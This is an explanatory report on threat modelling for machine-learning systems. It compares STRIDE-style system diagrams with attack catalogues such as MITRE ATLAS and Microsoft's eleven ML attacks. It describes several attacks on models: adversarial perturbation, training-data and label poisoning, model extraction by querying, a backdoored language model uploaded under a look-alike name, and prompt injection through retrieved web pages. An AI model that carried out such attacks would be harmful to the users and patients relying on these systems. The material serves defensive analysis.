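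An analyst who read the wording literally could easily have decided that this entry didn't apply, because MITRE's examples are malware detectors and biometric login systems, and a model that calculates insulin doses doesn't "identify" anything. MITRE's label for the entry, "Predictive AI", is a better guide than the wording. Labels like this also save time, since analysts of the glucose system can skip everything that MITRE has marked only for generative or agentic AI.

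Suppose the manufacturer trained its model from scratch on records in which outside clinicians had entered the correct dose. Part of the finished record might look like this.

| ATLAS entry | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evade AI Model | Applies | An attacker on the Bluetooth link can choose what the model receives, and the app accepts any plausible reading |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data | Unknown | Outside clinicians supplied the doses, and nobody has asked who could change them |
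| AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model | Does not apply | The manufacturer did not use anyone else's model |
| Poisoned AI Agent Tool | Does not apply | The system contains no agent |

"Unknown" should be a separate verdict from "inapplicable". Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that analysts have to see into every part of development and deployment to judge an attack, and often they can't. When nobody has found a way to carry out an attack, marking the entry "unknown" instead of "inapplicable" leaves a question that somebody can put to the supplier.

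ATLAS has 178 techniques and sub-techniques, whereas STRIDE raises 42 questions about the same system. At five minutes per ATLAS entry, an analyst would need about 15 hours to check them all. CyberDefenders suggests a quicker method, going through the tactics and asking what an attacker could do with the access that the system exposes. A public interface to a model exposes it to extraction and evasion, and learning from users' data exposes it to poisoning. This method is probably enough for a first look, but it doesn't record which entries the analyst considered, and having that record is one of the better reasons to use a catalogue.

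### Attacks that a diagram doesn't suggest

Adversarial perturbation is the standard example of an attack that came out of research. In 2013 a group led by Christian Szegedy found that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong answer. STRIDE's question about tampering covers someone altering an image on its way to a model. But an analyst who knows only conventional software would probably assume that a tiny change has a tiny effect, or that staff would spot any change large enough to matter, and so wouldn't investigate further. The diagram's arrows and trust boundaries don't show the weakness, because it is in what the model has learned.

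Shostack made this point himself in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), a post on his blog, Shostack + Friends, about Microsoft's new list of eleven attacks on machine learning. He wrote that he would not generally expect a STRIDE-centred analysis to uncover perturbation attacks "without special training for the analysts". His experience gives this admission considerable weight, though it is an expectation, not a test result.

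The condition about training also matters, because special training would consist largely of learning about known attacks, so a trained analyst works with a small catalogue in mind. Shostack's remark is good evidence that analysts need to know what is in the catalogues, but weaker evidence that they need to go through one entry by entry. He also left open whether to treat the new attacks as subsets of the STRIDE categories or build a new model for them.

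Model extraction is arguably even harder to see on a diagram. CyberDefenders describes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's red team, the staff who attack the company's own systems to test them, targeted an internal model that allocated cloud resources. They queried the model until they could build a working copy, then looked for inputs that the copy handled badly and used those to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. A diagram of that system would show queries going in and answers coming out, as its designers intended. An analyst would see a threat there only if they already knew that enough answers can be used to copy the model.

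Catalogues can also remind analysts of people who are easy to overlook when listing assets, such as a bribed labeller. In the ATLAS entry on compromised data, MITRE warns that an adversary can poison a private dataset by changing the labels a labelling service produces.

That entry might even have helped at the solar plant by giving an analyst a reason to ask whether the loggers' signatures covered the labels. A vaguer entry on "poisoned training data" probably would not have. How much a catalogue helps therefore depends a lot on how specific its entries are.

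### Names, evidence and a record

A catalogue gives different teams the same names for threats. This is useful in hazard analysis, where security engineers often find the threats and safety engineers work out the consequences. If the security engineers cite AML.T0015, the ATLAS number for evading a model, the safety engineers can read the same description. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an assessment by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. OWASP maps its list of language model risks to ATLAS and to NIST's work, so teams that use different catalogues can still compare their findings.

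The names in catalogues do change. The 2025 edition of NIST's AI 100-2 replaced "abuse" with "misuse", but *MITRE ATLAS explained*, by the security vendor Vectra AI, lists NIST's four main classes of attack as evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse. CyberDefenders advises people to cite the release of ATLAS they used. Shostack similarly thought in 2020 that Microsoft's documents should have names and version numbers so that people could discuss them more precisely.

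Evidence that an attack is real can convince an engineer who considers it theoretical, and it can show that a planned safeguard is too weak. In one ATLAS case study, researchers edited a public language model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. They put it on a model-sharing site under the original's name with one letter missing. The altered model's accuracy on a standard test differed from the original's by 0.1%, so a manufacturer who had planned to detect poisoned models by measuring their overall accuracy would need another method.

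MITRE's grades of evidence are easy to misread, though. "Evade AI Model" has the top grade, which means that an attacker has used the technique somewhere, but the grade doesn't show how hard it would be to attack a particular insulin model. A grade of "feasible" means that nobody has reported an attack outside research. That doesn't mean an attack is unlikely, so a hazard analyst considering a possible death shouldn't drop the entry because of that grade.

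The record of a lookup is useful because it includes the threats that the analysts rejected. If a list of threats drawn from a diagram doesn't mention backdoors, a reader can't tell whether the analysts ruled them out or never thought of them. A full lookup has a line for each catalogue entry, so if the analysts rejected backdoors, an auditor can find that line and read why. The lookup won't record threats that are missing from the catalogue, but the auditor knows which catalogue the analysts used and can compare it with another.

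### Entries don't come with a location

A catalogue entry describes an attack in general terms, and the analyst still has to find where in the system it could happen. Shostack illustrated this in the same post with Microsoft's example of a perturbation attack, in which noise added to an X-ray image makes a model take a normal scan for an abnormal one. Microsoft stated that the attacker needs no special privileges. Shostack sketched the system as he imagined it and disagreed. An attacker might well get a copy of the X-ray, perhaps because the patient posted it on Instagram. But to affect the diagnosis, the attacker has to put the altered image back, which requires permission to write to the hospital's store of clinical images.

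An analyst who accepted the published precondition without checking it would have been wrong about who could carry out the attack. They would have counted anyone with an internet connection as a possible attacker, instead of only hospital staff and people who had broken into the hospital's network, and so might have chosen the wrong safeguards.

Defenders of catalogues can reply that analysts are free to draw the system first. CyberDefenders recommends that teams map their AI systems from end to end before they go through ATLAS. Some catalogues also give partial help. Berryville sorts its risks by component, and MITRE labels its countermeasures with the life-cycle stages where they belong. This reply is fair, but defenders who make it concede most of the objection, because the analyst still needs a description of the system.

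### Keeping up with new attacks

Catalogues lag behind attacks, although the lag in ATLAS is shrinking. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE now publishes a release every month and has produced its first "rapid response" report, a quick analysis of a new incident. The project they describe helped MITRE add or develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, many of them for agents and language models.

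Frequent releases don't force analysts to repeat the whole lookup, because MITRE dates every entry. A team that checked its product against the September 2025 release could look at just the 35 or so techniques MITRE has added since, along with any it has revised. Much of this is quick if the team recorded the reasons for its earlier verdicts. The team must also revisit verdicts that its own changes have overturned. For example, if it ruled out a technique because the system contained no agent, it must reconsider that technique once it adds an agent.

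Catalogues inevitably lag somewhat behind attacks. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported a malicious agent tool that was stealing users' emails. MITRE added an entry on poisoned agent tools to ATLAS in January 2026, so an analyst relying on ATLAS that autumn would have found no entry by that name. An analyst examining a diagram might have asked what would happen if a tool became malicious, even without a reported case, because the diagram would show the tool as an external entity. Catalogues do better with attacks that exploit the peculiarities of models.

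### Ranks and ticks

A different problem with short lists is that their compilers rank risks for applications in general. OWASP kept the community vote as the basis for the 2026 edition of its language model list, but for the first time compared it with data on real incidents, 7,714 of them according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The vote and the data differed in places, and Invicti wrote in its headline that the top risk "almost didn't make it". If the two differ on what belongs at the top, the exact order shouldn't carry much weight.

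Neither incident counts nor votes measure how much harm an attack could do in the particular system a hazard analyst is studying. Incident counts show how often something happens, or how often people report it. Voters may well consider severity, but they have a typical business application in mind, not an insulin pump. A rare attack that kills a patient could rank below a common one that leaks email addresses, or be left off the list. ATLAS has no ranking, but its contributors have their own priorities. Of the 16 organisations that Cunningham and Dotter thank, five are banks and one, HCA Healthcare, runs hospitals.

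Hazard analysts can ignore the order of OWASP's top ten, since they start from losses and can rank threats by the losses they lead to. The cut-off is a problem for them, though, because the list omits any threat OWASP ranked below tenth. A top ten is therefore a reasonable way to start a conversation with developers but a poor basis for a hazard analysis. The longer catalogues are safer for that purpose.

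The last objection is that a busy team can complete a catalogue checklist in an afternoon by ticking boxes without thinking about the system, and the result will still look thorough. Thoughtworks hopes that ATLAS will help teams avoid this, but nothing in the format prevents it. Teams can also fill in a STRIDE table without thinking, by marking many of the cells "not applicable".

The remedy is to require a reason for each tick, specific enough for someone else to dispute. At the solar plant, a tick alone against "poisoned training data" would have hidden the mistake. If the entry had also said "handled, because the loggers sign each reading", any reviewer who knew that the company adds the labels later could have seen that the signatures don't cover them.

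## Microsoft's guidance: questions about the system and a list of attacks

Microsoft, which developed STRIDE, combines both methods in its advice on machine learning. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, give reviewers a set of questions about their own product, followed by a list of eleven attacks. They wanted security engineers and data scientists, who rarely have the same skills, to be able to discuss threats without learning each other's jobs. The questions are for both groups, while the list is mainly for the data scientists who will have to build the defences.

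### Questions about the product

The first group of questions concerns training data. Marshall and colleagues tell reviewers to assume that an attacker has compromised both the data and its supplier, and to treat the data's storage as part of the system. Reviewers ask questions such as "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" and "Who can contribute to the data sets you're training from?" For the glucose system, the answer to the second question includes the outside clinicians who entered the correct doses.

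The solar plant is a harder test. If a reviewer had asked how Lightsource would know about tampering, its engineers could have answered that the loggers sign every reading, which is true but misses the flipped labels. Another question in the same group is better: could the team trace a problem back to the point where it entered the dataset? To answer that, the engineers would have to trace the labels as well as the readings, and they would find that the labels start on the company's own platform.

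The second group is the closest to hazard analysis. Reviewers identify how the product could harm customers, online or physically. Marshall and colleagues call any scenario that someone could manipulate to injure users, physically or psychologically, a catastrophic risk. Their questions are less useful than that definition suggests, because only one of the eight mentions the physical world. Of the others, three are about trolls or bad publicity, three about leaks of data or of the model, and one about locking out legitimate users.

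The cross-references are odd too. For the questions about harm, Marshall and colleagues refer reviewers to membership inference, model stealing and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data by querying the model. All three extract information, and none would injure anyone directly. The examples include a self-driving car that ignores stop signs, but the reference to that kind of attack is under a different heading, on suppliers, so a reviewer who followed only the references for customer harm would miss it.

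The third group covers dependencies, meaning everyone whose data, models or software the product relies on, and everyone who builds on it. Reviewers ask why the team uses each supplier and how it checks that the supplier can be trusted. They also ask "What is the impact of a false-negative?", which for a model that reads scans might be an untreated tumour. Although this half of the guidance is meant to be about the system, it also includes a small catalogue lookup. Marshall and colleagues tell reviewers to collect news stories about attacks on similar products and work out what the same attacks would do to their own.

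### The eleven attacks

The list comes from *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a taxonomy by researchers at Microsoft and Harvard. More than 200 papers on attacks against machine learning had appeared in two years, and practitioners were struggling to keep up. Marshall and colleagues, including Siva Kumar, turned the taxonomy's attacks into a working reference. They divided perturbation into four variants and poisoning into two, and added severities, defences and the nearest parallels in ordinary security.

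| Attack | What the attacker does | Parallel in ordinary security | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Perturbation | Alters an input so that the model errs | Remote elevation of privilege, or temporary denial of service | Critical if the attacker chooses the error, otherwise Important |
| 2. Poisoning | Contaminates the training data | A machine the attacker has taken over, or denial of service | Critical if aimed at particular cases, otherwise Important |
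| 3. Model inversion | Reconstructs private training data | Information disclosure | Important, or Critical for personal data |
| 4. Membership inference | Learns whether a record was in the training data | A privacy problem | None |
| 5. Model stealing | Copies the model by querying it | Information disclosure, perhaps | Important or Moderate |
| 6. Reprogramming | Makes the model do a job its owner never intended | Abuse of an account | Important to Critical |
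| 7. Physical-world examples | Alters an object so that the model misreads it | Elevation of privilege, remote code execution | Critical |
| 8. Malicious provider | Recovers a customer's training data | Information disclosure | Important or Moderate |
| 9. Supply chain | Tampers with a model that others download | A compromised third-party component | Critical |
| 10. Backdoor | Trains a model to fail on chosen inputs | A compromised software update | Critical |
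| 11. Software dependencies | Exploits ordinary bugs beneath the model | A compromised open-source component | Up to Critical |

The last entry is a reminder that attackers can also break into the software beneath a model, which Marshall and colleagues think is still easier than attacking what the model has learned. Microsoft warned in *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) that relying too heavily on academic work about adversarial attacks oversimplifies the problem. An analyst who used only the eleven entries would be doing roughly that, since ten of them concern the model or its data.

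Siva Kumar and colleagues advise engineers to browse the list of failures before turning to the threat modelling guidance, which opens with questions about the product. An engineer who follows both documents therefore reads the list, answers the questions, and then reads about the attacks again in more detail. This order seems unplanned, but it is reasonable because the engineer already knows what poisoning is when asked who can contribute to the training data.

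The list also had a successor, a matrix of attacks on machine learning. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) reports that the company worked on the matrix with MITRE and 11 other organisations in 2020, and that it later became ATLAS. The company behind STRIDE therefore also helped start the most detailed of the catalogues.

### Severity for whom?

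The severities mostly follow the parallels. If an attacker can make a model return an answer the attacker chose, Marshall and colleagues reason that the attacker now controls the model, so they compare the attack to remote elevation of privilege and rate it Critical. If the attacker can only add noise that produces an arbitrary wrong answer, they compare the attack to a temporary denial of service and rate it Important.

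This makes sense for a spam filter, but much less for the glucose system. Suppose one attacker on the Bluetooth link can choose the reading that the app receives, while another can only replace readings with random plausible values. The first has more control, but a random reading can also produce a fatal dose.

Poisoning raises the same problem. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers added malicious records, at a rate of 8%, to a dataset for predicting doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The dose changed by about 75% for half of the patients. The same attack would get the lower of the two ratings for poisoning if the attacker only wanted to ruin the model.

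The physical-world entry has a more suitable severity rating. In the example, an attacker shines light of a certain colour on a stop sign, a car's image recognition no longer recognises the sign, and the car drives through. Marshall and colleagues rate this Critical, as a safety engineer would hope. But they give the same rating to a backdoor that lets a virus past a virus scanner, so "Critical" doesn't distinguish a possible death from an infected computer. They give membership inference no severity rating because they consider it "a privacy issue, not a security issue" and leave the response to privacy staff. A hazard analyst can accept this omission more easily, since membership inference doesn't change anyone's diagnosis.

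Siva Kumar and colleagues had separated attacks from safety more explicitly. For each attack, they record whether it compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability. They reserve the phrase "Safety of the system" for six failures that happen without an attacker, such as when a model is used in conditions unlike those it was trained on. In one of their examples, somebody puts a sticker on a stop sign to trigger a backdoor, and in another, the wind knocks the sign down. The car may drive into the junction in either case, but they classify the first as a failure of confidentiality and integrity and the second as a failure of safety.

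The 2019 guidance covers only the eleven attacks and leaves out the six failures marked as safety problems. A companion document for sorting reported vulnerabilities, also by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), is explicitly limited to malicious behaviour. Hazard analysts would have to add the six back themselves, with some care. In *Failure Modes in ML*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Pai (2019) asked whether it was common to combine failures of a component with failures of the process used to develop it. One of the six, "incomplete testing", is a reason why nobody caught a fault, not something a model does. An analyst who listed it beside a misread stop sign would be mixing causes at two different levels.

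Microsoft (2023) later changed its ratings with a new severity classification for vulnerabilities in AI systems. The rating for perturbation depends on what the attacker gains. Microsoft rates it Critical if the attacker can steal another user's data or act with that user's privileges without the user doing anything, and Important if the user has to click on something. If the attacker can only change the model's output, Microsoft calls the problem a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately under its responsible AI principles.

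Under this scheme, an altered reading that makes the pump deliver an overdose might count as acting on the patient's behalf. If the altered reading instead makes the app display an overdose for the patient to inject, it looks like a content-related issue. The scheme handles poisoning better because the rating depends on who could be harmed. Microsoft rates poisoning Critical when the model's decisions affect other people and Low when they affect only the attacker. It now also rates membership inference, as Moderate or Low depending on how confidential the data is.

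These ratings are meant to help a software company decide which bugs to fix first. They may do that well, but using them to rank threats to a medical device would be risky. Handing wrong outputs to another team is also risky. In *How to deploy AI safely*, Zunger, Microsoft's deputy chief information security officer for AI, describes a security team that calls something a privacy problem while the privacy team calls it a security problem, so neither deals with it. A wrong dose could easily be neglected in the same way.

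### Shostack's criticisms

In a post on Shostack + Friends, Shostack reviewed the 2019 documents within a few months of their release. He liked the combination of very general questions about harm with very specific attacks, which he called a "multi-scale view" and had not seen explored much. Most of his objections were to the questions.

The main criticism was that the questions come too late. "How would you know?" sounds like something a security adviser would ask a team just before launch. Shostack wanted teams to discuss these questions while they were still designing the product, and he showed how to reword them, for example by asking how you *will* know if your data is poisoned. He also added a question that only makes sense early on, about what the team will do each time it adds a new data source.

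The solar plant shows why timing matters. Before Lightsource built its platform, adding a signature that covered the labels would have been a small change to the design. Once the system is running, the company has to change the platform and decide whether to trust each label it has already stored. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe engineers using the guidance to find threats before they deploy a system, but a team could do that as late as the week before launch.

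Microsoft has since adopted Shostack's view. Zunger tells teams to think about what could go wrong from the day they have the idea until they shut the system down. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) presents Clarity, a free tool that questions a team about its aims and possible failures before anyone writes code. If the team later changes its description of the problem, Clarity flags the failure analysis as possibly out of date. Microsoft argues, much as Shostack did, that by the time a red team finds a design mistake, most of the system exists and the developers have to start again.

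Shostack was also puzzled by the advice to change "the way you view trust boundaries". As far as he could tell, it meant that teams should consider where their training data comes from and notice the boundaries there. He would have told them to include the training data in the data flow diagram. He is right that the principle isn't new. But the diagram of the glucose system followed the drawing rules and still left out the training data, because it showed the product in use. Telling analysts to draw the training stage as well would fix this, and would be clearer than telling them to change how they view trust boundaries.

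His third complaint was that bias hardly appears. The reviewers' questions mention biased data, but mainly as something that trolls submit. Shostack's own examples were facial recognition that works less well for some races and software that marks down job applicants because of their names. He thought distributional shift, one of the six unintended failures, was a poor prompt for finding bias, because a model can learn bias from data that represents the world accurately. This gap matters to hazard analysts because a biased model can cause harm without an attacker. A glucose model that predicts badly for one group of patients will recommend wrong doses to them every day, and an analysis limited to threats wouldn't find it.

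### Assets first, in 2026

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, a 2026 post on the company's security blog, partly fills that gap. It lists the reinforcement of bias and models' uneven performance across languages and dialects among the risks that teams should take as seriously as technical ones. The post is mainly about generative AI and agents. One of its headings is "Start with assets, not attacks".

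Microsoft's list of assets goes well beyond data and passwords to include users' safety, their trust in the system, their privacy, the integrity of instructions and prompts, and the integrity of an agent's actions. Injury to a user is a loss in Leveson and Thomas's sense, so a team that writes down "user safety" first starts where a hazard analyst would. Microsoft then has the team ask "What actions should this system never take?" In the glucose system, one answer might be that the pump must never deliver more than a certain amount of insulin in an hour. The pump could enforce that limit whatever the model recommended, so the limit would also work against attacks the team had not thought of.

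This doesn't remove Shostack's older objection that assets don't lead directly to threats. The post's next step is therefore to examine how the system really operates: how people use it, what outside data it takes in, which tools it can call, and where a human has to approve something. This is a loose form of system-based enumeration. It has no counterpart to the STRIDE table, which forces an analyst to consider every element, so a team could skip a data flow without noticing.

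The post is more specific about prompt assembly, in which software combines the developer's instructions, the user's request, stored memories and retrieved documents into the text that a language model receives. Microsoft treats this as a security boundary in its own right. Suppose the glucose app gained a chatbot that used web pages to help answer questions about doses. A diagram would show a boundary between the web and the app. But once the software had pasted a page into the prompt, the model could not reliably distinguish the page from the manufacturer's instructions, and a sentence on the page could change the advice. An analyst who drew prompt assembly as a separate process could ask about this threat at that point in the diagram.

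Microsoft also wants teams to consider accidents. Users may overestimate what a system can do, use it for a purpose its designers didn't intend, or accept wrong answers because the errors are hard to spot. All of these can cause a hazard, although none is a threat. For example, a patient may inject whatever dose the app displays. They also make threats worse, because a patient who never questions the app won't question a dose that an attacker has altered.

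The last change is to how the team ranks its findings. Analysts often multiply impact by likelihood, which can push a rare catastrophe far down the list. Microsoft proposes that impact should decide the priority and likelihood the kind of response. It argues that rare errors occur often at scale, and this holds even for fairly small products. A meter that takes a reading every five minutes produces 288 a day, so with 10,000 patients the model receives 2.88 million. An error that occurs once in a million predictions will then occur about three times a day.

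Hazard analysts should find this ranking more useful than the 2019 severities, because it is based on the harm rather than on how much control the attacker has. The advice on responses needs more caution. Microsoft suggests that teams may rely on people to review and escalate rare but severe failures, but an automatic pump could deliver the overdose before anyone opened the report, so that failure needs an automatic safeguard.

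### The list remains

Microsoft also published the new approach as a design pattern, a short reusable template called *Complete AI threat modeling*. It follows the same order as the blog post. Teams identify assets, map the real architecture, including how the software constructs prompts, and then work out how someone could misuse the system. They document data flows and trust boundaries during the design phase, which answers two of Shostack's criticisms. The third is again unaddressed, since the pattern does not list bias against groups of people among its challenges.

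Microsoft calls this kind of threat modelling a mindset, not a one-time checklist, and in February 2026 it described its whole security process for AI in similar terms. But the pattern includes a table of five resources, two of which list threats. For agents that use tools, Microsoft links to OWASP's list of threats to agentic AI. For generative applications that handle sensitive data, it links to the 2019 guidance.

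The second link is a poor fit for the advice it accompanies, which is to treat outside inputs as untrusted and keep them separate from the system's instructions. That advice is a defence against prompt injection, but none of the eleven attacks in the 2019 list is prompt injection. The nearest is reprogramming, where the example is a company that builds a deepfake generator on somebody else's facial recognition service. A team that followed the link to learn how attackers plant instructions in documents would instead find material on noisy images and spam filters.

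The older guidance is probably still better for the glucose system, which has no prompt or agent. The system's weak points include its training data, about which Marshall and colleagues ask more than a dozen questions. The 2026 texts mention poisoning, but their instructions for mapping a system concentrate on prompts, memory and tools, so an analyst could follow them without asking where the training data came from.

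Between 2019 and 2026, Microsoft mainly changed where analysts are supposed to begin and how much weight they should give to harm to people. It still combines questions about the system with lists of attacks. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories to a taxonomy that was little more than a year old. The first version drew partly on threat modelling exercises across the company, so analyses of particular systems had supplied entries for the catalogue. Microsoft argues for sharing such results because an attack on one agent will often work on another with small changes, which is also the best argument for looking attacks up in a catalogue.

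Microsoft's guidance still doesn't connect threat modelling to safety engineering. *New tools and guidance*, Microsoft's March 2026 announcement of the patterns, lists threat modelling for AI and the principles of safety engineering as separate items. A team that wants to trace how an altered input could injure a patient has to read both and make the link itself.

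## What a complete list of threats would be

Analysts who start from the system and analysts who start from a catalogue both want a complete list of threats, but they are thorough about different things. A threat combines a place in the system with a way of attacking it. For example, the altered glucose reading combines the Bluetooth link with tampering, and the flipped labels at the solar plant combine Lightsource's own platform with data poisoning.

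Threats can be laid out in a grid with a row for every place and a column for every way of attacking, so that each cell is a threat. An analyst using system-based enumeration goes through every row but considers only the attacks they know. Hernan and colleagues warn that people who rely on their own ideas also miss attacks they know but don't remember at the time. With catalogue lookup, the analyst goes through every column in the catalogue but considers each attack only for the places that come to mind.

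Both analysts can therefore miss a threat even if the diagram shows where it would occur and the catalogue lists the attack. Suppose the manufacturer starts retraining the glucose model on readings patients' apps send to the cloud. When the analyst with the diagram considers tampering on the arrow from app to model, she thinks of one patient getting a wrong dose. The analyst with the catalogue reads the entry on data poisoning and thinks of the clinicians who supplied the original doses. Neither notices that someone could send false readings through the app to poison the next version of the model, which would put every patient at risk.

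The grid is a simplification. A backdoor needs two cells, one for the poisoned training data and one for the trigger in a live input. The rows also depend on how finely the analyst divides the system, as with collection and labelling at the solar plant.

### What analysts can claim

An analyst who calls a list complete could mean any of three things, and the two methods support different ones.

| Claim | System-based enumeration | Catalogue lookup |
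|---|---|---|
| We examined every element | Yes, for the elements on the diagram | No |
| We considered every known attack | Only if the analysts also use a catalogue | Yes, for the attacks in that release |
| We found every route by which an attack could cause this hazard | No | No |

The first two claims are modest, but an outsider can check them against the diagram or the catalogue, and they show where the analysis stopped. Taylor, in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, a report from Denmark's Risø laboratory, argues that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they haven't investigated. A threat analyst who can name the diagram and the catalogue release has done something similar for threats.

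Hazard analysts would most like to make the third claim. Proving it requires a description of every state the system can be in and every way it can move between states. Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy (2017), in *Is my attack tree correct?*, work through an example small enough for this. An attacker outside a building wants to reach a safe in the second room without a camera detecting him. He can climb through the window if it is open, or he can collect two keys, switch off the camera and use the doors. Each state consists of the attacker's position, which has three possible values, and seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether the camera is on. That makes at most 384 states, few enough for a computer to check whether the analyst's list of routes matches the building.

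The check covers only what the description includes. If the building has a skylight that nobody included, the list can pass and still omit the easiest way in. The same limit applies to the computer-checked proof in *Higher Order Model Checking in Isabelle for Human Centric Infrastructure Security* (2023), which concerns attack trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal into smaller goals. It shows that if an attacker can reach a bad state in the model of the system, a valid attack tree exists for that state. It does not show that the analysts have listed every route to it.

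The glucose system is much harder to describe than the building, because a description would have to cover how the model responds to every possible series of readings. Even without a learned model in the system, Audinot and colleagues found that they could not generate attack trees entirely automatically because of the complexity. Hazard analysts should therefore assume that their list is missing some routes, and include safeguards that don't depend on the list, such as the hourly limit on the insulin pump.

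### Catalogues sorted by element

The two methods are less different than they look, because STRIDE came to rely on stored knowledge of past flaws and attacks. Microsoft first documented its threat modelling in a 1999 memo by Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, and the table of STRIDE categories for each type of element came later. Shostack reports that the table derives from an unpublished analysis of known flaws, taken from a public list of software vulnerabilities and the files of Microsoft's security response centre. A cross in the table therefore means roughly that engineers had tended to see that kind of threat in that kind of element. Shostack doesn't claim that the table applies universally, and suggests that other organisations might replace its threats with their own.

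Microsoft's 2006 reference book on secure development introduced the twelve threat trees. Hernan and colleagues explain that the trees help keep analysts from overlooking known attacks, and that engineers can add new attacks as people discover them. A catalogue does the same job. Shostack expanded the set to 15 in *Threat Trees* (2014). An analyst wondering how someone could impersonate the glucose meter would turn to the tree for spoofing an external entity. One of its branches is "factory default credentials", which might prompt the analyst to ask whether every meter ships with the same pairing code.

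*Developer-Driven Threat Modeling* (Dhillon, 2011) describes an approach from the technology company EMC that relies even more on stored knowledge. As Scandariato and colleagues explain, analysts add details to the data flow diagram, such as a component's programming language or whether a flow carries web traffic or database queries. They then compare the diagram with a library of 35 patterns. One pattern is a process with a web interface, and wherever it occurs, the analysts must consider cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. Dhillon cited 30 industrial projects and reported that this approach found threats as effectively as STRIDE and took less time, but Scandariato and colleagues note that the comparison is anecdotal.

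The trees and the patterns are both catalogues sorted by element. SAFECode's *Threat Modeling at Scale* (2023) defines a threat library as a guide for identifying threats "based on design patterns or other criteria", a definition broad enough to also include ATLAS.

Someone who prefers to start from the system could reasonably reply that the sorting matters. A directory of a town's residents contains the same names whether it is sorted by surname or by street, but only sorting by street helps a postman check that he has visited every house. An analyst who works through the trees has to consider the Bluetooth link, because it is a data flow and data flows have a tree. Working through ATLAS would make the analyst consider data poisoning, but nothing in it would prompt them to think of that link.

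However, sorting a catalogue by element doesn't guarantee that it has an entry for each cell. Shostack mentions that attackers could steal data from backup tapes or tamper with it, but he left the tapes out of the tree for tampering with a data store because stealing the data is far easier. That choice is sensible for most software companies. Tampering matters more to a hazard analyst, because stealing a backup of the glucose model's training data wouldn't give anyone a wrong dose, but altering it might.

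Another difference is that STRIDE's questions are open, so an analyst who asks what tampering would do at a particular point can give an answer that nobody has recorded. The gap between signing and labelling at the solar plant was one such answer. Shostack's trees leave room for these answers by ending in a branch called "other", which, he jokes, makes each tree technically complete. He advises that mainly security experts, people learning to be experts and people with very high-value targets should spend much time on that branch. A team building an automatic insulin pump probably belongs in the last group.

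The methods therefore all use stored knowledge, but they differ in how they sort known attacks and in how much they leave to the analyst. The only obstacle to pairing every element with every listed attack is the work involved.

### Measuring what a list misses

Researchers usually judge a list of threats by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported threats that are correct. Recall is the share of the threats in a reference list that the analysts found. If analysts report 20 threats, 16 of which are correct, and the reference list contains those 16 and 24 others, precision is 80% and recall is 40%. For hazard analysis, low recall is usually worse than low precision, because a false threat only wastes some time.

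Calculating precision requires someone to judge each reported threat, but calculating recall also requires a list of what the analysts should have found, and whoever writes that list partly decides the result. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) is an extreme example from the testing of tools that look for flaws in code. Its reference list is the findings of the security company Snyk's own scanner, so the scanner has 100% recall on all 17 types of flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on four of them. These figures show where the model and the scanner disagree, but a real flaw that only the model found would not raise the model's recall.

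Experts often write the reference list for threat models. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* that experts can overlook threats, disagree, or work at different levels of detail. They suggest using applications deliberately built with known vulnerabilities. An analyst who misses one of these vulnerabilities has certainly missed something real. But the analyst may report threats that match none of the planted vulnerabilities, and Adamov and colleagues still count these as valid because threat modelling has "no theoretical upper limit" on the number of valid threats.

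If there is no upper limit, analysts have to decide how finely to divide threats before they can write a complete list. An altered glucose reading could be one threat, or two if they separate high readings from low ones. In the experiment by Scandariato and colleagues, the diagrams contained an average of 214 threats when the experts counted each element separately, but only about 60 when they counted each kind of threat once. Recall figures from different experiments are therefore hard to compare.

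### Estimating what neither list contains

Analysts on a real project have no reference list, but they can estimate how many threats they have missed by comparing two lists that different people made independently. This method, capture-recapture, comes from biology. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to Petersen, who devised it in 1896 to count fish migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark. Biologists catch some animals, mark them and release them, then catch a second sample and count how many are marked. If half the second sample is marked, the first catch probably included about half the population.

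For threats, let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the lengths of the two lists, *m* the number of threats on both, and *N* the unknown total. The share of the second list that is also on the first should be about the same as the share of all threats that is on the first:

*m* / *n*₂ = *n*₁ / *N*, so *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose one group of analysts finds 30 threats with STRIDE, another finds 24 with ATLAS, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 24 / 12 = 60. Together the groups have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 threats, so an estimated 18 are on neither list. The estimated recall is 50% for STRIDE, 40% for ATLAS and 70% for the two combined.

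This calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a threat more likely to be on the other. That is doubtful here because people who use STRIDE and people who maintain ATLAS read much of the same research, so both are likely to find a famous attack and miss an obscure one. The following invented system has 88 threats, but the analysts would see the same numbers as before.

| | Well-known threats | Obscure threats | Total |
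|---|---|---|---|
| In the system | 16 | 72 | 88 |
| On the STRIDE list | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| On the ATLAS list | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| On both lists | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| On neither list | 1 | 45 | 46 |

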